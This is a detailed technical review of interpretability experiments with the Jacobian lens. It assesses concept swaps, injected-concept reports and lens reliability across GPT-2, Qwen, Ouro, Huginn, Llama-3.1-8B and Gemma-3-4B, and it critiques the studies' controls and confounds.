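The researcher claims that none of the five models can report what is in its workspace, even where the researcher can read the content and change the answer by editing it. The evidence is in the last column of the table. Of the 54 valid names the models gave in total, only two were readable in the lens, in the middle band, before the model said them.

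This test runs in the wrong direction to show whether a model can report its workspace. It should start with something in the workspace and ask the model for it, but the researcher started with what the model said and looked for it in the lens. A low score shows that the name wasn't visible in the lens earlier, perhaps because the model hadn't yet settled on one, the lens missed it, or the pass mark was strict. None of these would mean that the model failed to report something it held.

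The choice of layers also matters. The researcher read the lens in the middle third of each network, which ends about 67% of the way through. Gurnee and colleagues show "Soccer" at a depth of about 92%, and naming France depended on vectors between 75% and 92%. If they had stopped reading at 67%, they might have missed many of Sonnet's names too. But they find that the lens already ranks the candidates in roughly the right order at earlier layers, so Sonnet might still have scored better than the small models.

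On two-hop prompts, the lens could read the unstated concept in the middle third in 47 of the 73 cases that the Qwen3 models had answered correctly, and in 13 of 22 for GPT-2, compared with 2 of 54 names. A two-hop prompt makes the model work out a concept early because later steps need it. When asked for any animal or any country, the model can leave the choice until just before it answers. On this reading, the small models have nothing to report in the middle third because of the task rather than a failure of access.

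The write-up describes no swap of the name itself, so the category-naming test that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 remains untried on these five models. It may well succeed on some of them, as it did on Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-1, though even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model was reporting the swapped content or the swap had just made the word more likely. But no experiment on these five models supports the claim that small models can't report swapped contents.

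### A lens that did worse than the simpler one

The zeros for GPT-2 are informative only if the J-lens gives usable directions in that model. In September 2026 a self-described beginner published a test, again informal and unreviewed, that casts doubt on this. The beginner fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small and medium and compared it with the logit lens.

The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the word that the model predicted, over 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were practically tied, at ranks of 221 and 220. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked that word between about 1 and 43 at every layer, while the J-lens typically ranked it in the thousands in early layers, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens.

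A programming error is unlikely to have caused this, even though the beginner rewrote the method instead of running Anthropic's code. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should, and the computed derivatives matched the effect of small changes to the real network to within about one part in a million. Too little data isn't a good explanation either, because a fit on 150 texts gave nearly the same result as the first fit on 30.

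The choice of tokens mattered more. The opening tokens have unusually large vectors, and leaving them out of the average improved the lens. The average of the median ranks in early layers fell from 8,320 with every token included to 1,937 without the first 16 and 408 without the first 32. The J-lens still did worse at every layer, but a twentyfold improvement from one setting shows how fragile the fit is on this model. The ranks were still falling at the last value tried.

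The comparison measured how well the next word can be recovered from a middle layer, which the J-lens isn't designed to do. *The Jacobian lens*, a web tutorial, treats agreement with the next word and readability of intermediate concepts as separate goals. A loss on next-word agreement is therefore weak evidence against the lens's ability to read hidden concepts.

The beginner also ran a test closer to the lens's purpose, with words up to five places ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave the right word a log-probability 8.6 to 9.1 lower than the logit lens did, making it more than 5,000 times less probable. The shortfall was smaller on GPT-2 medium at every distance, growing from 5.0 for the nearest word to about 7.3 for the furthest. If anything, these results suggest that the shortfall shrinks with scale, although the beginner took the GPT-2 medium results as a sign that things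 get worse.

The J-lens loses on GPT-2 partly because its rival, the logit lens, works well there. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compares the logit lens with several trained lenses on GPT-2 and on much larger Llama models, and finds that the logit lens's failures depend on scale. On GPT-2 it can still be used to pick an effective layer for edits, and its agreement with the trained lenses declines as models grow. The J-lens therefore has the least to correct on GPT-2. That would explain a narrow loss, but it hardly explains ranks in the thousands.

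*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the resources needed to run the method, suggests a mechanism. The engineer fitted the lens to GPT-2 medium, leaving out the first 16 tokens of each text, and also found that the lens predicted the next word less well than the logit lens. The Jacobian had a few dominant channels, which are directions it amplifies about ten times as much as the part of the signal that passes straight through the layers. These channels favour grammar and punctuation over content.

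The remedy was to add a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian:

J′ = J + λI

When λ is zero, the mixture is the J-lens, and when λ is very large, it ranks words almost as the logit lens does. Larger values of λ steadily improved the predictions at all layers. At layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian seems to have contributed something the logit lens lacked. The margin is small, and the author warns that the quality results come from one model and one measure, some of them from only 32 samples.

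Nothing comparable has been found in small Qwen models. *The Jacobian lens* fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 Wikipedia texts, much as the July researcher did for Qwen3. This lens beat the logit lens on all six of Anthropic's sets of test prompts, though both scored close to zero on two of them, poetry and word association. On the two-hop set it scored 0.530 against 0.262, where a higher score means that the hidden concept is easier to read. These tests looked for hidden concepts, while the GPT-2 tests looked for upcoming words, which may partly explain the difference between the two families. *The Jacobian lens* did not run swaps on Qwen3.5-0.8B.

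In one of the tutorial's examples, the lens can read the relevant concepts in the model's middle layers, but the model doesn't produce the answer. The prompt is French for "the season after summer is". The lens ranks "season" and "summer" near the top in those layers, where the logit lens has them below rank 999. But the model's preferred next word is "année" (year), at 67 percent, and "automne" (autumn) gets about 2 percent.

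### How common words inflate a rank

The September test exposed a problem that affects any score based on ranks. In GPT-2, the rescaling step before the final readout ends by adding a fixed vector β, so that

logits = W_U · (rescaled vector) + W_U · β

The second term raises or lowers each word's score by a fixed amount, whatever the text. Both lenses include it because they share the model's final step. A commenter on Anthropic's summary of its paper had estimated the term's correlation with the logarithm of word frequency at about 0.67. The beginner measured 0.656 on a sample of 300,000 tokens.

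A lens that has learned nothing about a text will therefore still rank common words near the top, and it will score fairly well because the next word is often a common one. When the beginner subtracted the fixed term at the lowest layer of GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank for the right word worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens was still worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so word frequency doesn't explain the gap between them. But 40,992 is far worse than the roughly 25,000 expected from random guessing, which suggests that the J-lens was pushing the right words down at this depth.

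The confound produced a badly misleading result in another attempt. The beginner kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each Jacobian and set the rest to zero. The J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across all 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged mostly to two coordinates of GPT-2 that are known to take abnormally large values.

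Swap scores are less vulnerable to word-frequency bias than lens scores, because they compare the same word before and after an edit. The fixed term is present in both runs, so it can't raise a target by itself, though it does give common targets a higher start. It can also bias the results if an edit removes much of the information in the vector without adding anything useful. The fixed term then makes up more of what is left, so common words rise and rare ones fall. A random edit of equal size would reveal this effect, at least roughly, but the July write-up doesn't report one. The top-five rate on GPT-2 was zero, so frequency can't have inflated it.

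The commenter also suggested that estimates of how many concepts J-space holds are too high for the same reason. After removing the fixed term, the commenter found that the words in GPT-2 small's workspace were rarer than the median word. The same check on GPT-2 large didn't show this, so the suggestion may not hold even across GPT-2 models.

### What 0 of 22 can mean

The July researcher treats GPT-2 as a negative control, a model known to lack a workspace, to show that the method doesn't find one everywhere. But a good negative control needs independent evidence of absence, and the main evidence that GPT-2 has no workspace is that the swaps failed.

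The researcher offers a second measurement. In the Qwen3 models, the lens's top directions hold about twice as much of the activations' variance as expected by chance (1.97 to 2.14 times). In GPT-2, the ratios are 1.00 and 1.05. The researcher calls the two measurements independent, but both rely on the same fitted lens. If the lens's directions are poor in GPT-2, they will hold no more variance than random ones and swaps along them will fail, whatever the model contains.

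A short calculation shows how much a poor direction costs. Suppose that a model represents Canada along a direction u of length one, that the activation extends s units along it, and that the lens supplies a slightly wrong direction v whose cosine with u is ρ. Ignoring everything else in the vector, the activation extends sρ along v. Removing that much of v reduces the extent along u by sρ × ρ, or

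amount of Canada removed = s · ρ²

With a cosine ρ of 0.7, the edit removes about half of the concept. With 0.3, it removes 9 percent, and if the direction for Brazil is equally inaccurate, it adds only 9 percent of the intended amount. The inaccuracy affects reading less, because the lens's score for Canada is multiplied only by ρ and can still be higher than the scores for most other words. This would produce the pattern in GPT-2, where the lens could read the intermediate concept in 13 of 22 cases but no swap worked.

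The dominant channels in GPT-2 medium could add to the problem. If a few directions dominate the Jacobian, the J-lens vectors may be nearly parallel, as they are in Mamba-2. That would weaken the edits or, with some formulas, reverse them. The band of edited layers may also be too wide, because Lin and Chanin had to edit fewer layers on small models, and GPT-2 small has only twelve.

The researcher's own explanation also remains possible. A model can represent a concept without using it, and GPT-2 might reach its few right answers through direct associations, such as from "webs" to "eight", without using the concept of a spider. Swapping that concept would then change nothing, even with perfect directions. It is also possible that GPT-2, which got only 8 percent of the prompts right, may not have learned what follows from the new concept either. But Qwen3-0.6B got only 9 percent right, and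 three of its eight swaps still put the new answer first.

A positive control would narrow this down by using the same lens and layers with an edit that should work if the directions are any good. The naming swap is the natural choice because J-lens vectors are supposed to promote their own words. If swapping Canada for Brazil doesn't make GPT-2 output "Brazil" when the prompt asks for a country, the fault probably lies in the lens or the edit, and the 22 failures are weak evidence about how GPT-2 reasons. If the naming swap works and the two-hop swap still fails, the case for a real difference between GPT-2 and Qwen3 becomes much stronger. Repeating the two-hop swaps along logit-lens directions, which appear to be sound in GPT-2, would be another check, as would using the corrected Jacobian with λ above zero.

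## Ouro, Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B: size against type of training

A looped transformer sends its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it predicts the next word. This gives it the depth of a much larger model without the extra parameters.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid ran eleven families of experiments from the Claude study on two small looped models and on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. They conclude that success followed "training interface, not scale". The small models did beat the large one at naming a swapped word, but the large one was best at reasoning with a swapped concept. The three models also differ in too many ways for the study to separate the effect of training from that of size.

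### Swapping a concept in a model that loops

Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, so each token passes through 192 layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). During training, the model had to predict the next word at the end of every loop, so each loop has to end with vectors that the model can convert directly into words.

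Huginn-0125 has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, of which the middle four repeat. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained it on 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). They varied the number of rounds at random, averaging about 32, and scored only the final output. Each round also receives the encoded prompt again. Wang and Reid ran the model for 16 rounds, for a total of 68 layers.

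They treated every pass through a layer as a separate layer and fitted the J-lens to the result. On Ouro, a single lens aimed at the final output showed little but punctuation in the first three loops, so they fitted one lens per loop, aimed at the end of that loop. On Huginn, a lens works only within about two rounds of the point it is aimed at, so for the swaps they used four lenses, aimed at rounds 4, 8, 12 and 16.

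Wang and Reid made the swap by projection transfer at every token position. They applied it to layers 24 to 48 of Qwen, to the middle layers of Ouro's second, third and fourth loops, and to the stretches of Huginn covered by its last three lenses.

### Four tests on three models

In the flexible generalisation test, one swap has to change the answers to several questions, as when Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in Sonnet 4.5. In the injected-concept test, Wang and Reid added a concept's J-lens vector to the tokens of the user's instruction and asked the model what it was thinking of. The table shows the results at the highest strength they tried.

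| Test and criterion | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, new word in top five | 69% | 106 of 133 (80%) | 124 of 126 (98%) |
| Naming, new word at rank 1 | 49% | 67% | 98% |
| Injected concept at rank 1 | 0 of 101 | 31% | 0 of 97 |
| Two-hop, answer follows the swap | 47 of 90 (52%) | 26 of 90 (29%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |
| Two-hop, correct without an edit | 57 of 90 | 43 of 90 | 25 of 90 |
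| Flexible generalisation, answer follows the swap | 80 of 192 (42%) | 73 of 192 (38%) | 25 of 192 (13%) |

None of these rows has a random-control rate. Wang and Reid ran controls for a different experiment, in which they removed a concept without replacing it. Removing the direction of an unrelated word left every correct answer unchanged on all three models. It's therefore unlikely that just any small disturbance changes answers, but these controls don't measure how often a random edit as large as the swap would succeed.

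In the flexible generalisation test, Ouro succeeded 73 times, nearly matching the 76 successes in 192 trials that Gurnee and colleagues reported for Sonnet 4.5 at the same nominal strength. All 48 trials with number words failed on Ouro, as they did on Sonnet. So a model with 2.6 billion parameters can reason with a swapped concept about as often as a large commercial one, at least on simple questions about countries, months and animals.

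Huginn has the highest naming score of the three, but it almost never produces the answer that follows from a swapped concept. This is partly because it has less knowledge, having answered only 25 of the 90 two-hop prompts correctly before any swap. But even if all five of its successes were on those 25 prompts, its success rate on them would be only 20 percent. The same calculation gives upper limits of 60 percent for Ouro and 82 percent for Qwen.

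A better explanation for the 98 percent may be that Huginn's internal vectors are close to words at every depth. The logit lens gives the next word at 15 to 25 percent of positions throughout Huginn's loop, but at no more than 9 percent between layers 8 and 40 of Qwen. When Wang and Reid removed the direction of the answer word, Huginn lost all 28 of its correct answers, while Qwen kept 19 of 36. A naming swap on Huginn may therefore be close to editing the output. If so, Huginn's near-perfect score is weak evidence that the model reports anything.

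### Which loops respond

On Ouro, the success of a swap depends on how many loops it covers. The counts below are from the flexible generalisation test, with 48 trials per category.

| Where the swap was applied | Countries | Months | Animals | Total of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 73 (38%) |
| Loop 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 40 (21%) |
| Loop 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 48 (25%) |
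| Loops 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 (7%) |

A swap in loop 3 alone succeeded in 29 percent of trials. Wang and Reid infer that an edit has to cover every remaining loop. This holds for months and animals, but for countries editing one loop works almost as well as editing three.

Tracking the ranks of both answers from loop to loop suggests why single-loop swaps fail. In the failed trials with a swap in loop 2, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original returned to first place. The later loops apparently recomputed the original answer from the prompt. A swap in loop 4 fails for a different reason. The original answer already ranks first when the loop begins, and the edit typically raises the new one only to rank 11.

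Huginn responds to swaps only near the end of a run. Swapping in the last stretch alone gave the same 25 successes as swapping in all three, while swapping only in the stretch before it worked about 3 percent of the time. This is probably because Huginn receives the prompt in every round and keeps rebuilding its answer from it, so a much earlier swap has little chance of lasting. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing the encoded prompt partway through a run with one that differed by a single word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when only the last few rounds received the replacement.

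### What the training interface explains

Wang and Reid use "interface" to mean the points where content can enter the model's workspace, persist there or leave it as words. The end of each loop in Ouro is such a point because training forces the vectors there to be readable. Huginn also passes vectors from one round to the next, but its training doesn't require them to be readable, and Qwen has no loops.

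The best support for their conclusion comes from the injected concepts. Ouro named the injected concept outright in 31 percent of cases, and half of the concepts reached rank 2 or better. None of the 101 concepts injected into Qwen ranked better than 173rd, although Qwen has ten times as many parameters as Ouro. Huginn also failed, so looping alone doesn't seem to be enough. When the concept of lightning was injected, the word "lightning" rose from rank 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen and from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

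In naming, both small models beat Qwen, which supports the weaker conclusion that a high score doesn't require a large model. It doesn't require training on the intermediate loops either, since Huginn did best without any. Wang and Reid accept this and claim a role for such training only with newly injected concepts. The slogan about interface and scale is broader than that, and it fits the two-hop results poorly, since Qwen leads there by 23 percentage points.

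Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counts against any strong version of the claim. It reported injected concepts in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, and Wang and Reid describe it as a standard transformer. If they are right, a model can pass this test without loops or training at the end of each loop. Claude's size, its post-training or something else about it must then be enough.

We can't tell from only three models which of Ouro's differences matters. Ouro is the only one that makes a prediction at the end of every loop and the only one that loops its whole stack. Each token also passes through nearly three times as many layers as in either of the other models, and the training data are different. Any of these differences could explain a result in which Ouro succeeds and the other two fail. Wang and Reid acknowledge that architecture is confounded with training recipe and scale, since they tested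 one pretrained model of each kind.

Size is ambiguous in this comparison because Ouro has the fewest parameters but the most layer passes. Zhu and colleagues report that it matches ordinary models with 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. They attribute this to better use of knowledge, particularly in questions with several steps, because looping didn't increase how much knowledge the model could store. Two-hop swaps test that kind of question, so counting parameters probably overstates the gap between Ouro and Qwen.

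The lens may also suit some models better than others. With 50 J-lens vectors, Wang and Reid reconstructed 21.5 percent of the variance in Ouro's activations, 10.2 percent in Huginn's and 4.3 percent in Qwen's. An injected vector may therefore resemble normal activity more closely in Ouro than in Qwen. Swaps along the Qwen directions redirected 47 two-hop answers, so the directions are of some use, but they could still be too inaccurate for the injection test.

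One comparison in the study holds size constant. Wang and Reid repeated the suite on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which is Ouro after further training on about 8.3 million examples of mathematics, code, science and chat. Its naming score fell from 80 percent to 69 percent, the same as Qwen's. Injected concepts still ranked first in 31 percent of cases. So further training can apparently change the naming score by as much as the difference between Ouro and Qwen without changing the injection result.

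Earlier comparisons have similar confounds. The GPT-2 and Qwen3 models in *small models have a global workspace* differ in training as well as size, and so do the five models that Gong and colleagues tested.

Studies of injected concepts disagree within a single model family. *Same size, different mind*, a self-published test of Qwen2.5-Instruct, found no correct identifications at any of six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with 216 trials per condition. A 32-billion-parameter version trained for programming scored above the controls, which favours training over size as the explanation. But *introspection at scale*, also self-published, tested the same six sizes in 24,600 trials and found that detection improves from 3 billion parameters upward. Part of the disagreement may arise because a model can detect an injected concept without naming it correctly. In *Same size, different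 mind*, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model said there was an injected thought in 47 percent of trials but never identified it correctly.

### When Germany changes along with France

Success rates don't measure how much else a swap changes. Goltsev (2026) tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct in *The Model's Inner Stage*, a demonstration on a company blog. He replaced the France vector with the China vector at every token position in a band of middle layers, then asked four questions about France. As a control, he also asked for the capital of Germany, since the swap should not change that answer.

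*JLence*, a self-published code repository that appears to reproduce Goltsev's work, reports much the same results. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model's answers about France changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and renminbi for the currency. But its answer for the capital of Germany also changed to Beijing, and the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008 in *JLence* and to 0.006 in Goltsev's version. At 7 billion parameters, the answers about France still changed, but "Berlin" remained the top answer for Germany and "Beijing" had a probability of only 0.002 to 0.005.

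Goltsev blames the error on overlap between the vectors for European countries. To see how this could happen, suppose that an activation extends 10 units along the Germany vector, that the cosine between the Germany and France vectors is 0.6, and that the China vector is at right angles to both. The activation then extends 6 units along France, even though the prompt never mentions France. Projection transfer removes those 6 units and adds 6 units along China. The component along Germany drops to 10 − 6 × 0.6 = 6.4, so China is now almost as strong.

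With a cosine of 0.2, the same swap adds only 2 units of China and leaves Germany at 9.6. If countries are represented further apart in a larger model, the swap will be more precise but may not succeed more often. The swap already changed all four answers about France at 1.5 billion parameters, so a study that scored only those answers would miss most of the improvement at 7 billion.

This is still one pair of countries, one control question and two models. *JLence* also ran the test on Gemma-2-9b-it, which is larger but belongs to another family. The control failed badly there, and "Beijing" became the answer for Germany with a probability of 0.72. The 7-billion Qwen model was also imprecise in another test. When *JLence* swapped Spanish for French, the model named the wrong language, as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it also began to continue the Spanish passage in French, which Sonnet did not.

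### A study that would isolate size

To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to compare models from one family with the same training texts, tokenizer and training objective, and preferably no instruction tuning. Pythia would suit this comparison, because its developers trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same texts in the same order. Ouro allows a narrower comparison, because Zhu and colleagues also released a version with 1.4 billion parameters, which shares its early training with the 2.6-billion version and went through the same later stages.

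Several model sizes below 1 billion parameters would be worth including. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) measures how similar J-space is across 23 models from five families. The similarity grows with model size, mostly below roughly 1 billion parameters. Similarity between models is a different measure from swap success, but a change in how the models organise their J-lens vectors could plausibly make swaps start working.

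The comparison should also include only two-hop prompts for which every model correctly answers both the original question and the same question about the new concept. Otherwise, a model that can't correctly answer how many legs an ant has would be penalised for failing to output "6" after a swap. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40 and 60 percent requires about 97 prompts per model, if the results are independent. Pythia-2.8B answered 19 of 90 two-hop prompts correctly, so the test would need to start with about 460 prompts of similar difficulty, and more once smaller models have to answer them too. Easier questions, or a paired analysis of the same prompts across models, would reduce the number.

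Each model needs a working lens, because a difference in lens quality could be mistaken for an effect of size. In Goltsev's comparison, the logit lens matched the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final choice more often than the J-lens did in the middle layers. At 7 billion parameters, the J-lens matched more often at layer 20 (0.10 against 0.03). The J-lens did even worse on GPT-2 in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*. Researchers should also test whether the lens can identify known hidden concepts on new prompts, and use the naming swap as a positive control.

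Studies should choose the edit strength and the band of layers separately for each model, using prompts that don't count towards the result. Doubling the strength raised Sonnet's successes in the flexible generalisation test from 76 to 101, but cut Ouro's from 73 to 14 and Huginn's from 25 to 2. Using double strength for every model would therefore give Sonnet a large advantage, most of which would disappear at normal strength. Studies should also score random edits of equal size and control questions like the one about Germany, so that they can report precision and success separately.

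Testing Wang and Reid's claim about training would require new models. The simplest design has four looped models, two of each size. One model of each size would be trained to make a prediction at the end of every loop, and everything else would be the same. If that training is what makes injected concepts reportable, only the two models trained this way should pass. If size matters as well, the larger model should do better under at least one kind of training.

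## Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B: swaps that leave the answer unchanged

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the J-space part of the activations at a position that mattered for the answer did not change the model's answers. Replacing the remainder had as much effect as replacing the whole vector. Kawada and Kellis (2026) report this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a study of how models use information from outside sources. This result looks like the reverse of the naming result on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-space part put the new word in the top five far more often than the remainder did.

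### A wrong number from a calculator

The main task is multi-step arithmetic, such as 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The prompt also contains a value from another source, such as a calculator result of 137, and the model then answers the original problem. Acceptance is the share of problems on which the model's answer equals the shown value, which is 137 in this example.

For the swap, Kawada and Kellis used 60 problems and took replacement vectors from donor runs, in which the model did not adopt the value it was shown. They edited one token position in layers 19 to 30 of 32. To split each vector, they searched for up to 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, much as Gurnee and colleagues did. If P(h) is the J-space part of h, the two swaps are

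J-space swap: h′ = h + P(h_donor) − P(h)

remainder swap: h′ = h_donor + P(h) − P(h_donor)

The first takes the J-space part from the donor and keeps the rest of the original vector. The second does the opposite. These are the answers to the 60 problems:

| Edit | Shown value | Correct answer | Donor run's value | Another value | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3 | 0 | 29 | 0.467 |
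| Whole vector | 0 | 28 | 2 | 30 | 0.000 |
| J-space part | 28 | 3 | 0 | 29 | 0.467 |
| Remainder | 0 | 28 | 2 | 30 | 0.000 |
| Random subspace | 28 | 3 | 0 | 29 | 0.467 |

Acceptance could fall only on the 28 problems where the unedited model adopted the value. With so few problems, a J-space swap that worked about one time in eight could still have failed on all 28 by chance.

The result doesn't depend on the limit of 25 vectors. With limits from 5 to 200, acceptance stayed between 0.450 and 0.467 after the J-space swap and was always 0.000 after the remainder swap. The difference between 0.450 and 0.467 is one problem, and some of the random subspaces produced that difference too. Editing layer 19 alone gave the same pattern.

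The remainder makes up most of the vector, so replacing it might disturb the model enough to stop it from adopting the value. To test this, Kawada and Kellis replaced the change in the remainder with a random change of the same size, and acceptance fell to 0.350. It fell to 0.283 when they also swapped in the donor's J-space part. A random change of the J-space part's size, within the span of the chosen J-lens vectors, left acceptance at 0.467. Disturbance therefore explains some of the fall in acceptance, but the real remainder reduced it to zero.

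Qwen3-8B gave a similar but weaker result. It adopted the shown value on 25 of 60 problems both without an edit and after the J-space swap. The number fell to 15 after the remainder swap and 13 after the whole-vector swap.

### Whether this contradicts the result on Claude

The two experiments measure different things, partly because they scaled their edits differently. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space part and the remainder at equal size, while Kawada and Kellis moved both at their natural sizes. A J-space part that is too small to matter in Llama could still have a large effect if enlarged, so an obvious next test is to repeat the J-space swap at several times its natural strength.

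The swaps also differed in content. In the naming test, the researchers chose the J-lens vectors for two candidate answers. In Llama, they swapped whatever the search had found, and the J-space part of it contained commentary words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". Swapping those words may not change the number 137. Replacing one number's vector with another's would match the Canada test more closely, but it might also fail, as swaps of number words did on Sonnet.

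Acceptance is also scored differently from a naming test. It falls whenever the model stops giving the shown value, whatever it says instead, while a naming test counts only the chosen replacement as a success. After the remainder swap, only two answers matched the donor run's value, while the number of correct answers rose from 3 to 28. The edit seems to have stopped the model from using the shown value without making it use a particular replacement.

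The Llama result is evidence against the broad claim that whatever determines a model's answer must pass through J-space, but it is consistent with the finding that J-lens swaps can change which word a model names. Adopting a number from the prompt may differ from choosing a country because the model can copy the number from an earlier token without first representing it as a word to say.

Kawada and Kellis conclude that the state behind the decision lies outside the verbalizable workspace, but they also show that this depends on how the vector is divided. They also divided it using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with a few features. Swapping the 25 strongest features in each layer reduced acceptance from 0.467 to 0.117, and swapping the remainder reduced it to 0.067. Interpretable features can therefore produce much of the effect, even though the J-lens part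 does not.

The study also includes a verbal judgement that changes after a swap. Before answering, Llama called the shown value correct on 58 of 60 problems, whichever part the researchers had swapped. After answering, it called the value correct on 29 problems when unedited, but incorrect on all 60 after the remainder swap. The model could have reached that verdict by comparing the shown value with the answer it had just written, so the change does not establish that it was reporting on its edited state.

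### One token and one layer in Gemma-3-4B

Most of the swaps described so far cover every token position and a band of layers, which makes it hard to see where an edit takes effect. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, edited one vector at a time, at one token and one layer, and then reran the layers above. They worked with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Their swap is

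h′ = h − (h·o)o + s|h·o|n

Here o and n are the J-lens vectors for the old and new words, scaled to length one, and s is the strength. With s = 1, this equals sign-guarded transfer when h·o is positive. When h·o is negative, it brings the extent along the old word to zero before adding the new one, whereas sign-guarded transfer makes that extent more negative. For the vector (−2, 1) from the earlier two-dimensional example, the result is (1.2, 2.6), which extends 2.8 units along the target, compared with 0.4 after sign-guarded transfer.

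Each prompt had five solved examples followed by a new question, such as "France", to which the model should answer "Paris". The researchers swapped the concept France for Japan at the token "France" and checked whether the answer became "Tokyo". Unlike the two-hop test, this tests whether the answer follows the new concept even when the old one appears in the prompt. For comparison, they replaced the whole vector at that token with the vector at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. The table gives the success of J-lens swaps at strength 2 and at their best layer.

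| Task | J-lens swap | Random edit of equal size | Whole-vector copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

In the last two tasks, copying the whole vector usually changed the answer, so the vector held the necessary information, but the J-lens swap changed the wrong part of it. When swaps failed, the model usually kept its original answer. Even on the first two tasks, the swaps moved the vector by only 1 to 5 percent of its length.

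The lens shows beforehand which words are likely to fail. At a country's own token, it ranks the country first or second from layer 1 onward, but it ranks the words in the last two tasks only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses ("flat" has 24) tend to rank lower there. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in the J-lens, which favours words that have the same effect in most texts.

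### The layers in which a swap can work

Zahedi and colleagues found that a swap at a single token works only in layers where the J-lens can already read both words and later tokens have not yet received the relevant information from the edited token. They call the layer where this transfer has happened the handoff.

In one prompt, the model should give the opposite of "undue", which is "due". Replacing "undue" with "rural" at strength 4 makes it answer "urban", but only at layers 18, 19 and 20. At layer 12, the lens shows only formatting tokens for either word. At layer 18, it shows "undue", "carelessness" and "unduly" for "undue", and "countryside", "rural" and "farmland" for "rural". From layer 21 onward, the swap has no effect because the later tokens already contain information from "undue".

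The swap from "comfortable" to "unfold" has no such window. The lens doesn't rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23, after the handoff, and the model keeps answering "uncomfortable" wherever the researchers make the edit.

In the opposites task, the swap worked for only one of 100 pairs, "undue" and "rural", so the evidence for the lower edge of the window comes from very few successes. The full set of pairs gives it some broader support, because the worse the lens ranked the old word at its own token, the less the swap's change resembled the change made by a whole-vector copy (rank correlation −0.62).

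The upper edge has better support, because whole-vector copies show it without relying on a lens. The model answers "Moscow" when the prompt asks about Russia. The researchers replaced the whole vector at the token "Russia" with the corresponding one from the same prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22, the answer stayed "Moscow". The swaps also all stopped working after layer 21 or 22.

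The layer at which the handoff from an earlier token to the last one happens varies, even within one model. For the question "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", replacing the vector at "Dallas" with one from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24, while replacing the vector at the last token changed it only from layer 25.

In Llama's arithmetic task, the transfer is gradual. Kawada and Kellis measured the log-probability of the model's own most common wrong answer minus that of the correct answer. The difference averaged 9.95 when the prompt showed that wrong answer and 2.09 when it showed a different one. They then copied vectors from the second kind of run into the first, either at the shown value or where the model writes its answer.

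| Layer of the copy | Lead after copying at the shown value | Lead after copying at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 4.76 | 9.07 |
| 26 | 8.26 | 6.78 |
| 31 | 9.65 | 3.36 |

Up to layer 17, copying at the shown value brought the lead down almost to 2.09, so it replaced nearly all of that value's influence. By layer 31, it had almost no effect. Copying at the shown value and copying at the answer position had equal effects at about layer 25, or 79 percent of the way through the model. Even at layer 31, copying at the answer position left the wrong answer ahead on average, and such copies flipped the preferred answer on only 19 percent of problems at any layer, so choosing a layer after the handoff doesn't guarantee a new answer.

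### A concept can be readable where an edit to it fails

In the Dallas prompt, the unstated concept "Texas" is also among the lens's top five words in two places, at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same kind of swap gave the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs of American cities. For cities elsewhere, replacing the country gave the new country's capital in 98 percent of pairs.

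At the last token, the swap produced the new capital in at most 8 percent of American pairs and 22 percent of the others. On the Dallas prompt, it made the model answer "California", the same kind of error as the Mamba models' "Newton". The researchers infer that the model works out the capital from the concept at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. Alternatively, too few layers may remain after layer 23 to look up a capital. In either case, being able to read the concept at the last token did not reliably indicate that a swap there would work.

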